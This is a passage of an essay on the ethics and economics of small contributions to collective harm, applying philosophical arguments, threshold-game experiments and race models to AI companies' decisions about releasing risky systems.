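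One answer, from Parfit, is that a harm can count even if nobody perceives it. This is plausible for a poison that slowly damages the body. Kagan doubts that it works for pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels, and it is hard to say what an unfelt increase in pain would be.

Glover's own answer was to divide the harm. If it takes a hundred acts like one bandit's to cause a noticeable loss, that bandit has caused a hundredth of the loss. Kagan objects to counting shares this way. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four could have saved them all. The fifth person's help saved nobody, but an equal division credits that person with saving five lives, which could seem to justify staying with the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die.

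Kagan argues instead that every harm has a trigger. If no switch ever changed how the victim felt, a thousand switches would feel the same as none. Since they don't, at least one switch must make a difference, and each torturer has some chance of flipping it. Nefsky answers that this is a sorites argument in reverse. According to Venkatesh's summary of her view in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023), everyone has to confront the sorites paradox, so Kagan can't simply use it to refute his opponents.

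Who is right depends partly on the correct theory of vagueness. If epistemicism is correct, some switch crosses a hidden boundary, so Kagan's calculation applies. If supervaluationism is correct, it isn't true of any particular switch that it crosses a boundary, so it is unclear what it would mean for one torturer to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference.

The philosopher Zach Barnett defended the significance of tiny contributions in *No Free Lunch* (2018) without relying on a sorites series. A variant of Glover's story shows the kind of problem that dismissing them may create. Suppose each plate holds 200 beans and each bandit starts by taking 100 beans from his own villager, which leaves every villager with 100. The bandits then switch, one at a time, to taking a single bean from every plate. Each switch gives the bandit's own villager 99 more beans and takes one bean from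 each of the other 99 villagers. If one bean never matters, every switch helps one person a great deal and harms nobody. But once all 100 bandits have switched, every villager has 100 beans, the same as before the first switch.

A hundred real improvements cannot leave everyone only as well off as they were at the start. So either the loss of one bean sometimes matters, or "better than" can be circular, as the self-torturer's preferences are.

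Brian Hedden (2020) identified a limit to reasoning about expected differences. Venkatesh notes that such reasoning fails when infinities are involved. For example, if infinitely many people contributed to a harm, infinitely many would still be contributing after any one of them stopped. The number of AI releases is finite, so this is not a serious worry here.

### When the chance is far below the average

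Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that every harm has a trigger, but objects that the chance of triggering it can be much smaller than 1/*n*.

He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells them online. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would trigger the printing of 5,000 extra T-shirts.

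One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the trigger to have an expected effect of one extra T-shirt. The real chance is far lower. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95 per cent of the time. The chance of exactly 18,001 sales is then roughly 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt.

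Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for pet food, and farmers base herd sizes more on feed prices and available land than on small changes in the price of beef. Someone who turns off the lights at home slightly alters the voltage in the neighbourhood, but the power station does not measure so small a change. Even small buffers, if they are reliably present, leave only a tiny chance that one purchase affects production.

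Defenders of Kagan's argument can reply that buffers change with sales. A shop bases its spare stock on past sales, so if sales fall, it will eventually keep less. A customer who cannot tell when the next adjustment will come is then in the same position as the butcher's customer. This reply works for buffers that are adjusted this way, but not for Richard, who prints 20,000 T-shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000.

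Budolfson has shown that when many people together do great harm, arithmetic alone cannot establish that one person's expected share of it equals the average. Whether that share is close to the average depends on the facts of the case.

### The dispute about voting

The same question arises in elections, where a single vote almost never decides the result. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), Barnett argued that voting is still often worthwhile for someone who cares about the common good. His argument requires that electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen more than twice as much as voting burdens the voter, and that the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens.

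Suppose a country has a million citizens, the better candidate would benefit each of them by $100 on average, and voting costs $20 in time and trouble. The total benefit is $100 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth $100. Halving that to allow for votes that only turn a defeat into a tie leaves $50, which is still more than the $20 cost of voting.

To reach the figure of one in a million, Barnett assumes that the trailing candidate has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, and that at least half of such upsets have a margin of ten percentage points or less. The favourite then has at least a 5 per cent chance of receiving between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. If everyone votes, that range contains about 50,000 possible totals, so on average each has a chance of at least one in a million. Barnett also assumes that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly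 half the vote as any particular lower share, which he calls Partial Unimodality. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average total in the range, so its chance is also at least one in a million.

Amir Liron and David Enoch, writing in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), accept the other steps but doubt this last assumption. Suppose polls put a candidate called Daisy on 52 per cent, but a guru who controls 4 per cent of the vote may tell his followers to abandon her. She will get about 48 per cent if he does and about 52 if he doesn't, so a result of exactly 50 per cent is unlikely. A terrorist attack just before the election, or a group of voters whom the pollsters failed to reach, could have the same effect.

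Liron and Enoch also found the pattern in a real forecast. In the statistician Nate Silver's model of the 2014 US Senate elections, 52 Republican seats was the most likely result, but 49 or 50 seats was more likely than 51. They do not claim to know how common such cases are. They also agree with Barnett that the usual dismissal of voting is much too quick.

The danger from AI might also increase in large jumps. Suppose one new training method will either take the whole industry far past a danger point or fail and leave it far short. Then adding or removing one release would rarely change the outcome, even if the chance of catastrophe were high.

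### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This seems right about the torturers, but Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set. A torturer could say that his turn of the dial is not among the acts that cause the pain, because the pain would be the same without it. Parfit later admitted that the principles he added to settle this question excluded the acts he wanted to include.

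On the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, people act jointly when each intends to do their part in a shared project, and each is then accountable for what the group does. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology. This also shows a limit of the account, since the second friend can be accountable for the damage without having had a reason to act differently. Many harms also fall outside the account because they involve no shared project. Drivers, for example, do not set out to warm the planet together.

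Garrett Cullity, another philosopher, appeals to fairness. The torturers as a group ought not to hurt their victim, so if most of them give up their $50, it is unfair for one to carry on and take the money. But if nobody has stopped yet, nobody is taking advantage of anyone, so fairness gives the first torturer no reason to stop.

Glover had already argued that fairness matters less in cases of this kind than it seems to. If eight people need to get a car up a hill and two of them stand aside, the other six have to push harder. But a person who stays at home on election day doesn't make more work for other voters.

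Nefsky thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. In her version of the story, one member of the group, whom she calls Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, so his pushing does not move the car any faster or make the work easier for anyone. It would be odd to tell him that pushing is his fair share of the work, because it doesn't contribute anything. She calls this the superfluity problem, and she thinks it also affects the appeals to complicity and to sets of acts, because people cannot do their part in a project by doing something useless.

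She makes the same point with another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand men lie in the desert, painfully thirsty, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop. If the only concern were equality among the people with water, then once the others had given theirs away, the last person could just as well pour their pint on the ground. A good answer has to explain why the water should go into the cart.

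Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren replied in 2020 that adding to the water in the cart is enough to make someone part of the group that helps. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky agrees that the pint adds water but denies that this alone is a reason to give it. She tests this with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Eight dollars buys two bars, and a ninth adds to the money in the machine without buying any more food for the hungry hikers beside it. If adding to the water still seems worthwhile, she suspects this is because people already assume that the water will help.

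Her own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without changing which outcome occurs. Roughly, giving a pint of water can help as long as the men might still go thirsty because too few people have given. This fits how people ordinarily think about teamwork, but it is harder to say how strong a reason it provides to act. Kagan's calculation gives a number to compare with what a person would give up by acting, but knowing that an act would help is not enough to decide whether someone should give up a pint of water, a week's wages or a career.

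### A duty to organise

Some philosophers think each person's duty is instead to help bring about collective action. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that any moral principle forbids a single drive for fun, but thinks people should press their governments to deal with climate change. Frank Hindriks argues that when nobody can prevent a harm alone, people have a duty to join forces. Each person should approach others, persuade them to contribute, and then act with them. Baylor Johnson similarly says that people who overuse shared land should work towards an enforceable agreement.

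An agreement changes what many people do, so even a modest chance of bringing one about can be worth more than acting alone. Suppose a developer could cancel a release, try to persuade the whole industry to accept a limit, or do both. Cancelling the release would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The limit would lower it by 2 points, so a 5 per cent chance of persuading the industry gives an expected reduction of 0.1 points, ten times as much.

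This also fills the gap in Cullity's account, because it gives someone a reason to act before anyone else has started. But the inefficacy argument can apply to this duty too. A single signature on a petition may make no more difference than one drop of water, so the duty is strongest for people whose support would visibly change the chance of success. The duty also leaves open how a person should behave during the negotiations, or if they fail.

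### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

A contributor may also admit that an act does great harm but claim that it makes no difference, because someone else would otherwise do it. A hired killer who expects the client to hire somebody else makes this claim. Venkatesh calls it pre-emption and distinguishes it from the claim that an act is too small to matter, which is the one the bandits make.

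The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973). George, a chemist, is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks nobody should do such work, but he knows that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Kagan's reasoning doesn't apply here because, although appointing a scientist may well trigger a terrible outcome, by assumption George's refusal would not make the appointment any less likely.

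If *H* is the harm an act would do and *p* is the chance that someone else would do exactly the same harm instead, the expected difference the act makes is (1 − *p*) × *H*. When replacement is certain, this is zero however large the harm, but replacement is rarely certain. With a 90 per cent chance of replacement, an act that does 1,000 units of harm still makes an expected difference of 100 units. The replacement may also be slower or less able than the person who refused, which would reduce the harm. As Venkatesh observes about George, the replacement may instead be willing to do more dangerous research, which would increase it.

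Venkatesh shows how ordinary markets produce partial replacement. Where firms need permits to emit carbon dioxide, a household that cuts its emissions by one tonne frees up permits for firms to buy, so total emissions fall by less than a tonne. Some environmentalists therefore buy permits and never use them. In the clothing industry, a manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose orders to a cheaper rival that treats its own worse.

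In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell argues that it is not so bad for a moral theory to accept this excuse sometimes. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person's refusal achieves nothing, and the fault lies with the others. He sees a real problem only if everyone follows the theory correctly and they still bring about a bad result together.

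Replacement can lead to that result. Two companies might each be willing to hold back a dangerous system if the other did. If each expects the other to release, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve nothing, but only because the other is using the same excuse. Both then release, although neither would have done so if the other had held back.

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway also justifies less than people tend to assume, because a rival who supplied the same product would supply most of its benefits too. If George says his work does no harm because another chemist would do it, he cannot also take credit for providing research that the country needs. The benefits he can still claim are mostly private, such as the income that feeds his family. Someone who claims to be safer than their likely replacement is claiming to make a difference, and should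 be able to show that the difference is good.

### A researcher and a company at the frontier

Suppose a researcher is one of 1,000 people building a system whose release would add a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction. An equal share of that risk is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a world of about 8 billion people. The low probability alone is therefore not enough reason for the researcher to dismiss their share of the risk.

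Budolfson's point about buffers is a better defence. Large projects have spare staff and flexible deadlines, so the laboratory might release the same system on the same day without this person. Another defence is that the laboratory could replace them. If there is a 95 per cent chance that it would quickly hire someone equally good, the expected figure falls from 8,000 to 400, which is still a lot to weigh against one career. These figures depend on an invented risk, and a full comparison would include the lives the system might save. Neither defence works as well for someone with rare skills, whose departure could delay the project by months.

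Complicity applies more clearly to the researcher than to most contributors, because a laboratory's staff intend to build the same system, whereas drivers share no project. The staff also know one another and work in the same place, so they have a better chance than most people of acting together, for example by refusing to work on a release until it has passed an outside review.

If only five companies can build the most advanced AI systems, each is responsible for about a fifth of the activity rather than a ten-thousandth. A company's release may reach millions of users at once, so there is no long supply chain with slack to absorb its effect. Rivals may also bring forward their own plans in response. Even if one release adds only a little to the chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is not small, because the disaster would be global. The company also can't say that the release would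 have gone ahead without it, as the researcher sometimes can.

A company may defend releasing a risky system by saying that a competitor would soon release something similar. This argument is weakest for the company in the lead, because nobody else has an equivalent system yet. Suppose the leader's system would carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe for each year in use, and a rival will release an equally dangerous one in six months. By waiting until then, the leader would avoid a risk of about 0.05 per cent and give safety researchers six more months to work. If its release shows rivals what is possible and helps them catch up sooner, the leader is also partly responsible for the competing system it cites as justification.

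A company well behind its competitors can make the argument more plausibly, since comparable systems are already on sale. But its product then gives customers little they can't already get, and each further system in use may still add its own risk.

These companies also have a stronger duty to organise than drivers or voters do. Each of the five would have to persuade only four others, and any one of them could wreck an agreement by refusing it. So each has a large effect on whether there is an agreement, even if its next release alone would add little to the danger.

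## Groups facing a danger point nobody can locate

Whether five AI companies could agree to hold back depends partly on what they know about the danger point. If they all know that the next release will cause a catastrophe, no company gains by making it. If the danger point could lie anywhere in the next hundred releases, each company can regard its own next release as probably harmless, even though it has a small chance of causing the catastrophe. Economists study both situations with games that people play for real money.

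### When a known danger point makes restraint pay

In a threshold public-good game, each player chooses how much to give to a common fund. If the total reaches a set threshold, every player benefits, including those who gave nothing. If it falls short, the gifts achieve little or nothing. Companies that hold back releases to stay clear of a danger point are in much the same position, because each gives up income to make all of them safer.

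Suppose five companies have made ten releases each, and everyone knows that the fifty-first release will cause a catastrophe. The company that makes it would gain 10 units, but every company, including that one, would lose 100. Each company therefore holds back as long as it expects the others to do the same. Its choice is pivotal, meaning that it alone decides whether the catastrophe happens. All five holding back is a Nash equilibrium, because no company can do better by changing only its own choice.

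Reckless behavior is also an equilibrium. If a company is sure that a rival will make the fifty-first release, it can't prevent the catastrophe by holding back, and an extra release would earn it 10. The companies therefore have to trust one another, but once they do, none has a reason to cheat. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can work well under these conditions because the threat of catastrophe replaces penalties.

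Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be any of the next 20 releases. One more release has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the catastrophe, so the company that makes it has an expected loss of 5. The release earns 10, so the company goes ahead. But the expected loss to all five companies is 25, so as a group they would be better off without it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it.

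| Releases at which the danger point could lie | Chance that the next release reaches it | Expected loss to its developer | Expected loss to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 5 |

In general, suppose a release earns *g*, a catastrophe costs each of *N* companies *L*, and the danger point could lie at any of *R* positions. A company has a selfish reason to hold back when *L*/*R* is greater than *g*, and the group has a reason to hold back when *NL*/*R* is greater than *g*. With the figures above, when *R* is between 10 and 50, the group has a reason to hold back but no company has a selfish reason to. At 100 positions, even the group gains on average from another release.

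### Playing for a shared target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how people behave when they know the target exactly. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, which paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

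If the group reached its target, a player who gave a fair share of €20 kept the other €20. If nobody gave anything, a player kept €4 on average at a 90 per cent risk of loss, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Five of ten groups reached it at 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

The failures at 10 per cent cost the players nothing on average. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, since those groups knew the target and the odds and still lost money they could have kept. However, the players could not discuss their plans, and later experiments suggest this mattered. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the exact threshold reached it, and groups facing uncertainty did better when members signalled early that they were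 willing to share the burden equally. Uncertainty generally made success less likely, especially when players didn't know how probable the different thresholds were.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be hardly affected cooperation, whereas uncertainty about where it would start made cooperation collapse. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they looked for the amount of uncertainty at which the collapse begins. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for the common fund at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

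In one version, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had paid. Before paying, the students each proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

The theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour as the range of possible thresholds widens. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range has width *W*, one more chip lowers the probability of losing €15 by 1/*W*, so it is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. The chip pays for itself only if *W* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In every version, the group as a whole would still have gained by reaching the top of the range.

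| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more chip towards safety | Groups out of ten that avoided the loss for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 |

The six groups that fell short with a range of 145 to 155 still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With the three wider ranges, only one of the thirty groups lowered the probability of catastrophe at all, and by just 7 per cent. Many students still bought the cheap chips, so they had not become completely selfish, but they bought far too few.

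Their promises also became less reliable. When the threshold was exactly 150, 98 per cent of students gave at least what they had pledged. The figure was 80 per cent with the narrowest range, 55 and 46 per cent with the next two, and 18 per cent with the widest. The students' questionnaire answers help to explain this. They used pledges to announce what they meant to give when uncertainty was small, but mainly to encourage others to give when it was large.

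Real negotiators have more than one chance to act, and they may learn more along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore repeated the test over ten rounds with 240 people in Australia (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). Players in groups of six started with $40 each and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the experimenters gave some of these groups a narrower range of $84 to $156, and others a range of $108 to $132, without advance notice.

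Groups had an average 90 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe when the threshold was known and 42 per cent when it was uncertain. With the vaguer warning, the chance was 38 per cent. With the narrower warning it was 61 per cent, but each version had only ten groups, so the improvement over 42 per cent could easily have been due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the narrower warning increased payments, since groups that received it gave significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that received no warning.

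Even with the narrower warning, most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 from each player, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If each player had given $22 over the whole game, the group would have reached $132 and been certain to avoid disaster, but only two groups in ten did this.

Uncertainty hurt groups less here than in Magdeburg, where the chance of escape fell almost to zero when the range was widest. One reason may be that the players could see one another's payments after every round. The range also started at $0, so even the first dollars reduced the risk. The researchers' model predicted that a group with an uncertain threshold would give about $11 in total if its players acted only out of self-interest, but the groups gave an average of $101.

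### Paying to find the danger point

If uncertainty about the threshold causes the trouble, players might do better by paying for research. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, model this choice and name AI among the problems with this structure. In their model, a player owns *b* and can contribute a fraction *c* of it. If too few players contribute, each player loses *b* with probability *r*. Contributing instead of holding on to the money changes a player's expected payoff by

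*b* × (*r* × Piv − *c*),

where Piv is the probability that this player's contribution decides the outcome. Suppose contributing costs half of what a player owns and the risk is 90 per cent. Contributing then pays only if the player has more than a 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, chance of being decisive.

Knowing the threshold helps a player contribute only when it matters, so the information can never be worth more to that player than the cost of contributing, even if it would save the whole group. In the simulations, cheap information made groups more likely to succeed, and expensive information made them less likely to. When members shared the information they had bought, cooperation could start at lower levels of risk. False information did the most harm when it came from the best-connected members of a network.

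These results come from simulated players who copy successful strategies, but a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg is consistent with them. Groups provided the public good more often when participants could pay to learn the exact value of an uncertain threshold, and even more often when the others could see who had chosen to learn it. For AI companies, this favours shared research on dangerous capabilities. A company that pays for such research privately has no reason to consider how much its rivals would benefit.

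### From students to states and companies

The dividing line of about 16 chips in Magdeburg depended on the sums at stake, because it equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip. If each student had stood to lose €15,000, it would have been almost 16,000 chips. Someone who believed that a release might kill everyone, themselves included, could have a selfish reason to hold back even if the danger point might be almost anywhere. A government therefore can't learn from these experiments how precisely scientists must locate a danger point in AI. Hurlstone and colleagues say the same about the climate.

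A company may also have less to lose than the danger to its managers' lives suggests. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and managers who doubt the danger will give the loss little weight. The participants had no such doubts, because the experimenters told them that a threshold existed and where it could lie. AI companies disagree about both, so their position is closer to the versions of the game in which players don't know the probabilities, which had the worst outcomes.

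Unlike the students in these experiments, companies and states can make contracts, inspect one another's work and punish cheating. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer backs its limits with trade restrictions, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such measures when the danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone. But companies and states also differ greatly in wealth, which can make it harder to agree on a fair share. In an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, groups with rich and poor members did much better when the rich could announce that they would make up for giving too little at first.

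The experiments give good reason to expect that groups will show less restraint when they are uncertain where a danger point lies, since studies in different countries with different rules have found the same effect. Any particular success rate is much less reliable, because it usually comes from about ten groups.

### The arithmetic of the next step

Uncertainty about the danger point also matters to a laboratory with no rivals. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps, and the laboratory would notice at once if it crossed it. The first step has a 1/100 chance of crossing it. After 50 safe steps, 50 equally likely positions remain, so the next step has a 1/50 chance. After *k* safe steps, the chance is 1/(100 − *k*), which rises to 1/10 after 90 safe steps and to certainty after 99.

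In the earlier example, a safe record reassured the regulator because it suggested that the risk, which was the same for every release, was the lower of two possible values. Here each safe step makes the next one more dangerous, because the laboratory is getting closer to a fixed danger point.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no danger point exists and a 50 per cent chance that one lies somewhere in the 100 steps, with each step equally likely. The chance that the first step crosses it is 1/200. After 90 safe steps, the probability that a danger point exists has fallen from 50 to about 9 per cent. But if one does exist, it must lie in the last ten steps, so the chance that the next step crosses it has risen to 1/110. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its safe record makes a catastrophe less likely over the rest of the series, even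 though its next release is almost twice as risky as its first.

Dividing progress into smaller steps does not lower these probabilities. If the laboratory advances ten positions, it has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the danger point, whether it moves in one jump or ten single steps. Smaller steps help only if the laboratory learns something between them that would lead it to stop.

### Harm that arrives late

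Often nobody would notice the crossing at once. Suppose the harm appears only ten steps after the laboratory crosses the danger point, when it is too late to prevent it. After 50 steps without harm, the laboratory can rule out only the first 40 positions for the danger point. It has already passed ten of the remaining 60, so there is a 1 in 6 chance that it has crossed the danger point and the harm is still to come.

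| Steps taken without visible harm | Next step crosses, if crossing shows at once | Next step crosses, if harm shows ten steps later | Already crossed, if harm shows ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 0 |
| 50 | 1/50 | 1/60 | 1/6 |
| 90 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/2 |

After 90 steps, the laboratory has seen nothing go wrong and has an even chance of being past the danger point. If the harm took more than a hundred steps to appear, the laboratory could finish the whole series without any evidence of where the danger point was. A record of releases without visible harm is weak evidence of safety when the feared harm, such as a slow loss of control over important institutions, would take longer to appear than the record has lasted.

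The delay also weakens the incentive to hold back. After 90 steps, the next step has a 1/20 chance of crossing the danger point, compared with 1/10 when crossing shows at once. The chance is lower only because the laboratory may have crossed already. Someone who believes the damage is probably done has less reason to stop, even though their situation is worse.

Warning signs can restore the case for small steps. Suppose a visible sign always appears when the danger point is five positions away. A laboratory moving one position at a time can see the sign and stop, but one moving ten at a time might pass both the sign and the danger point in a single step. This is the best argument for releasing AI systems gradually, which some companies present as a safety policy. The argument holds only if the sign appears early enough for the laboratory to stop and the laboratory does stop.

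An unreliable sign gives much less protection. If a sign appears before only half of all danger points, a laboratory that faces a danger point and continues until it sees a sign will still cross that point half the time. False alarms also do harm, because people who have stopped several times for nothing may ignore the next warning. Barrett and Dannenberg mention both kinds of error in research on climate tipping points, and add that a sign may come too late for emission cuts to help.

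### A cap that nobody can adjust

If a decision-maker cannot tell whether they have crossed the danger point, it might be sensible to limit the activity in advance. Martimort and Guillouet (2020) examine this idea in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, using a model of a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. They cite Switzerland's four-year ban on growing genetically modified crops as an example of such a limit.

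In the model, the decision-maker chooses at every moment how much of the technology to use. Using *x* of it brings a benefit of ζ*x* − *x*²/2, which is greatest when *x* equals ζ. A disaster can strike even before the tipping point, at a rate of θ₀. Once total past use passes the tipping point, the rate jumps permanently to a higher level, θ₁, but crossing does not cause a disaster immediately. When a disaster does strike, the benefits end and a permanent stream of damage begins.

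A decision-maker who knows where the tipping point is uses less than ζ of the technology at first, and less and less as they approach the point, because each unit of use brings the higher risk closer. Once they cross it, they immediately increase their use to ζ, because further restraint no longer lowers the risk. A cap would be pointless, since it would only delay the benefits. It would also be pointless if they didn't know where the tipping point was but would notice at once that they had passed it. In both cases, the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later.

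The problem arises when a decision-maker can't tell whether they have passed the danger point. Each future benefit counts only if no disaster has struck by then, and the chance of disaster depends on total use so far. At the start, the decision-maker wants to commit to low use later, to protect the value of everything that follows. When the time comes, they reconsider and choose more use than they had planned. Economists call this time inconsistency. The laboratory has similar trouble keeping to its limit of ten releases, but here the cause is changing chances of survival rather than temptation or vague preferences.

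A fixed cap prevents such changes of plan, but it also stops the decision-maker from adjusting use in response to what they learn from the accumulating record. Martimort and Guillouet conclude that an initial cap is worth this loss of flexibility when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because the decision-maker would otherwise feel safe at first and use the technology too heavily.

That conclusion is delicate. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, a draft from the year before, Guillouet and Martimort (2019) reached the opposite result, that a fixed cap is never optimal because it means refusing to act on useful information. In *Acting in the Darkness*, a related working paper revised in 2026, Guillouet and Martimort (2023) found that decision-makers who can observe all past actions can work out how the risk has developed and follow the best path. Without that record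 they choose less well, but the loss is minor. If so, a cap does little to improve the decisions of a single well-informed decision-maker, and keeping a full record of past releases might achieve much of the same benefit.

*Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), the most recent version, gives a more convincing reason for a cap on early actions. It considers a society that cannot write rules for every situation and so leaves decisions to officials with biased beliefs about the danger. A cap limits how much damage those beliefs can do. Guillouet and Martimort call it second-best, since better-informed officials would not need one. This account fits AI better than the one with a single decision-maker, because the people who judge whether a system is safe enough to release often work for the company that will profit from it.

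The 2020 model does not justify a permanent ban. Stopping altogether is never the decision-maker's best choice, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually once the technology is in use, so caution can only delay it. Someone who thinks humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe entirely would have a stronger reason for holding back than the model's decision-maker has. The model also includes no rivals, so a company could not conclude from it that capping its own releases would be enough.

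### When developers race

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of competition between AI developers. In the model, several teams race to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system does not cause a disaster, which would ruin everyone.

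The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for its rival to win, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. With full enmity, it gains by doing so whenever *s* is above 0.2. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity *e* at 0.5, the second team gets 0.5*s* from the leader's victory and almost *s* − 0.2 from its own, so it gains by cutting safety only if *s* is above 0.4. With *e* at 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

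Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In a threshold game, by contrast, players do better when they know where the danger point is. A regulator who wants companies to share information might therefore encourage them to publish what they learn about dangers but not how close they are to the next system.

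The model treats the race as a single contest for one decisive system, so it does not describe danger that accumulates over many releases. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much safety each precaution adds. In practice, a team might cut safety further than the model predicts if it underestimates the risk, or less if it fears losing its customers' trust.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, presents a later model in which the race runs over many rounds. A developer can take precautions, or skip them to move faster and risk a disaster that wipes out its own gains. In a simple version with two developers, the prize is worth 1 per unit of time when both are careful, so each gets 0.5 on average. Skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and *p* is the probability that it then suffers a disaster. If both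 skip precautions, each gets 0.75 × (1 − *p*) on average. If only one does, it gets 1.5 × (1 − *p*) and the careful developer gets nothing.

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *p* is above one third. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless benefits from being careful only when *p* is above about 78 per cent. Between these figures, each has a reason to skip precautions even though both would do better if both took them, so a rule that binds both would help them. Below one third, the same rule would leave both worse off. A regulator who could not estimate *p* would not know which case applied. However, a disaster that also harmed the public would justify regulation at a lower probability than one that harmed only the developers.

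## How other technologies and the law have dealt with small contributions

Passenger trains once ran to Ithaca, a small city in New York State, in all weather. On fine days people drove, flew or took the bus, so the trains earned too little and the railway withdrew them. Each traveller had decided only how to travel that day, not whether Ithaca should have trains.

The loss of this service led the American economist Alfred Kahn to describe a general pattern that *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) treats as a market failure. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose option *x*. In the market, their choices add up to a decision X that is a hundred times as large. They might have voted against X if anyone had asked them directly.

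This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to know that a train will run in a snowstorm, and the railway loses $200,000 a year. Together, the residents value the service at $300,000 a year, which is more than enough to cover the loss. But the railway sells tickets for journeys, so it collects nothing from residents who value the service but don't travel.

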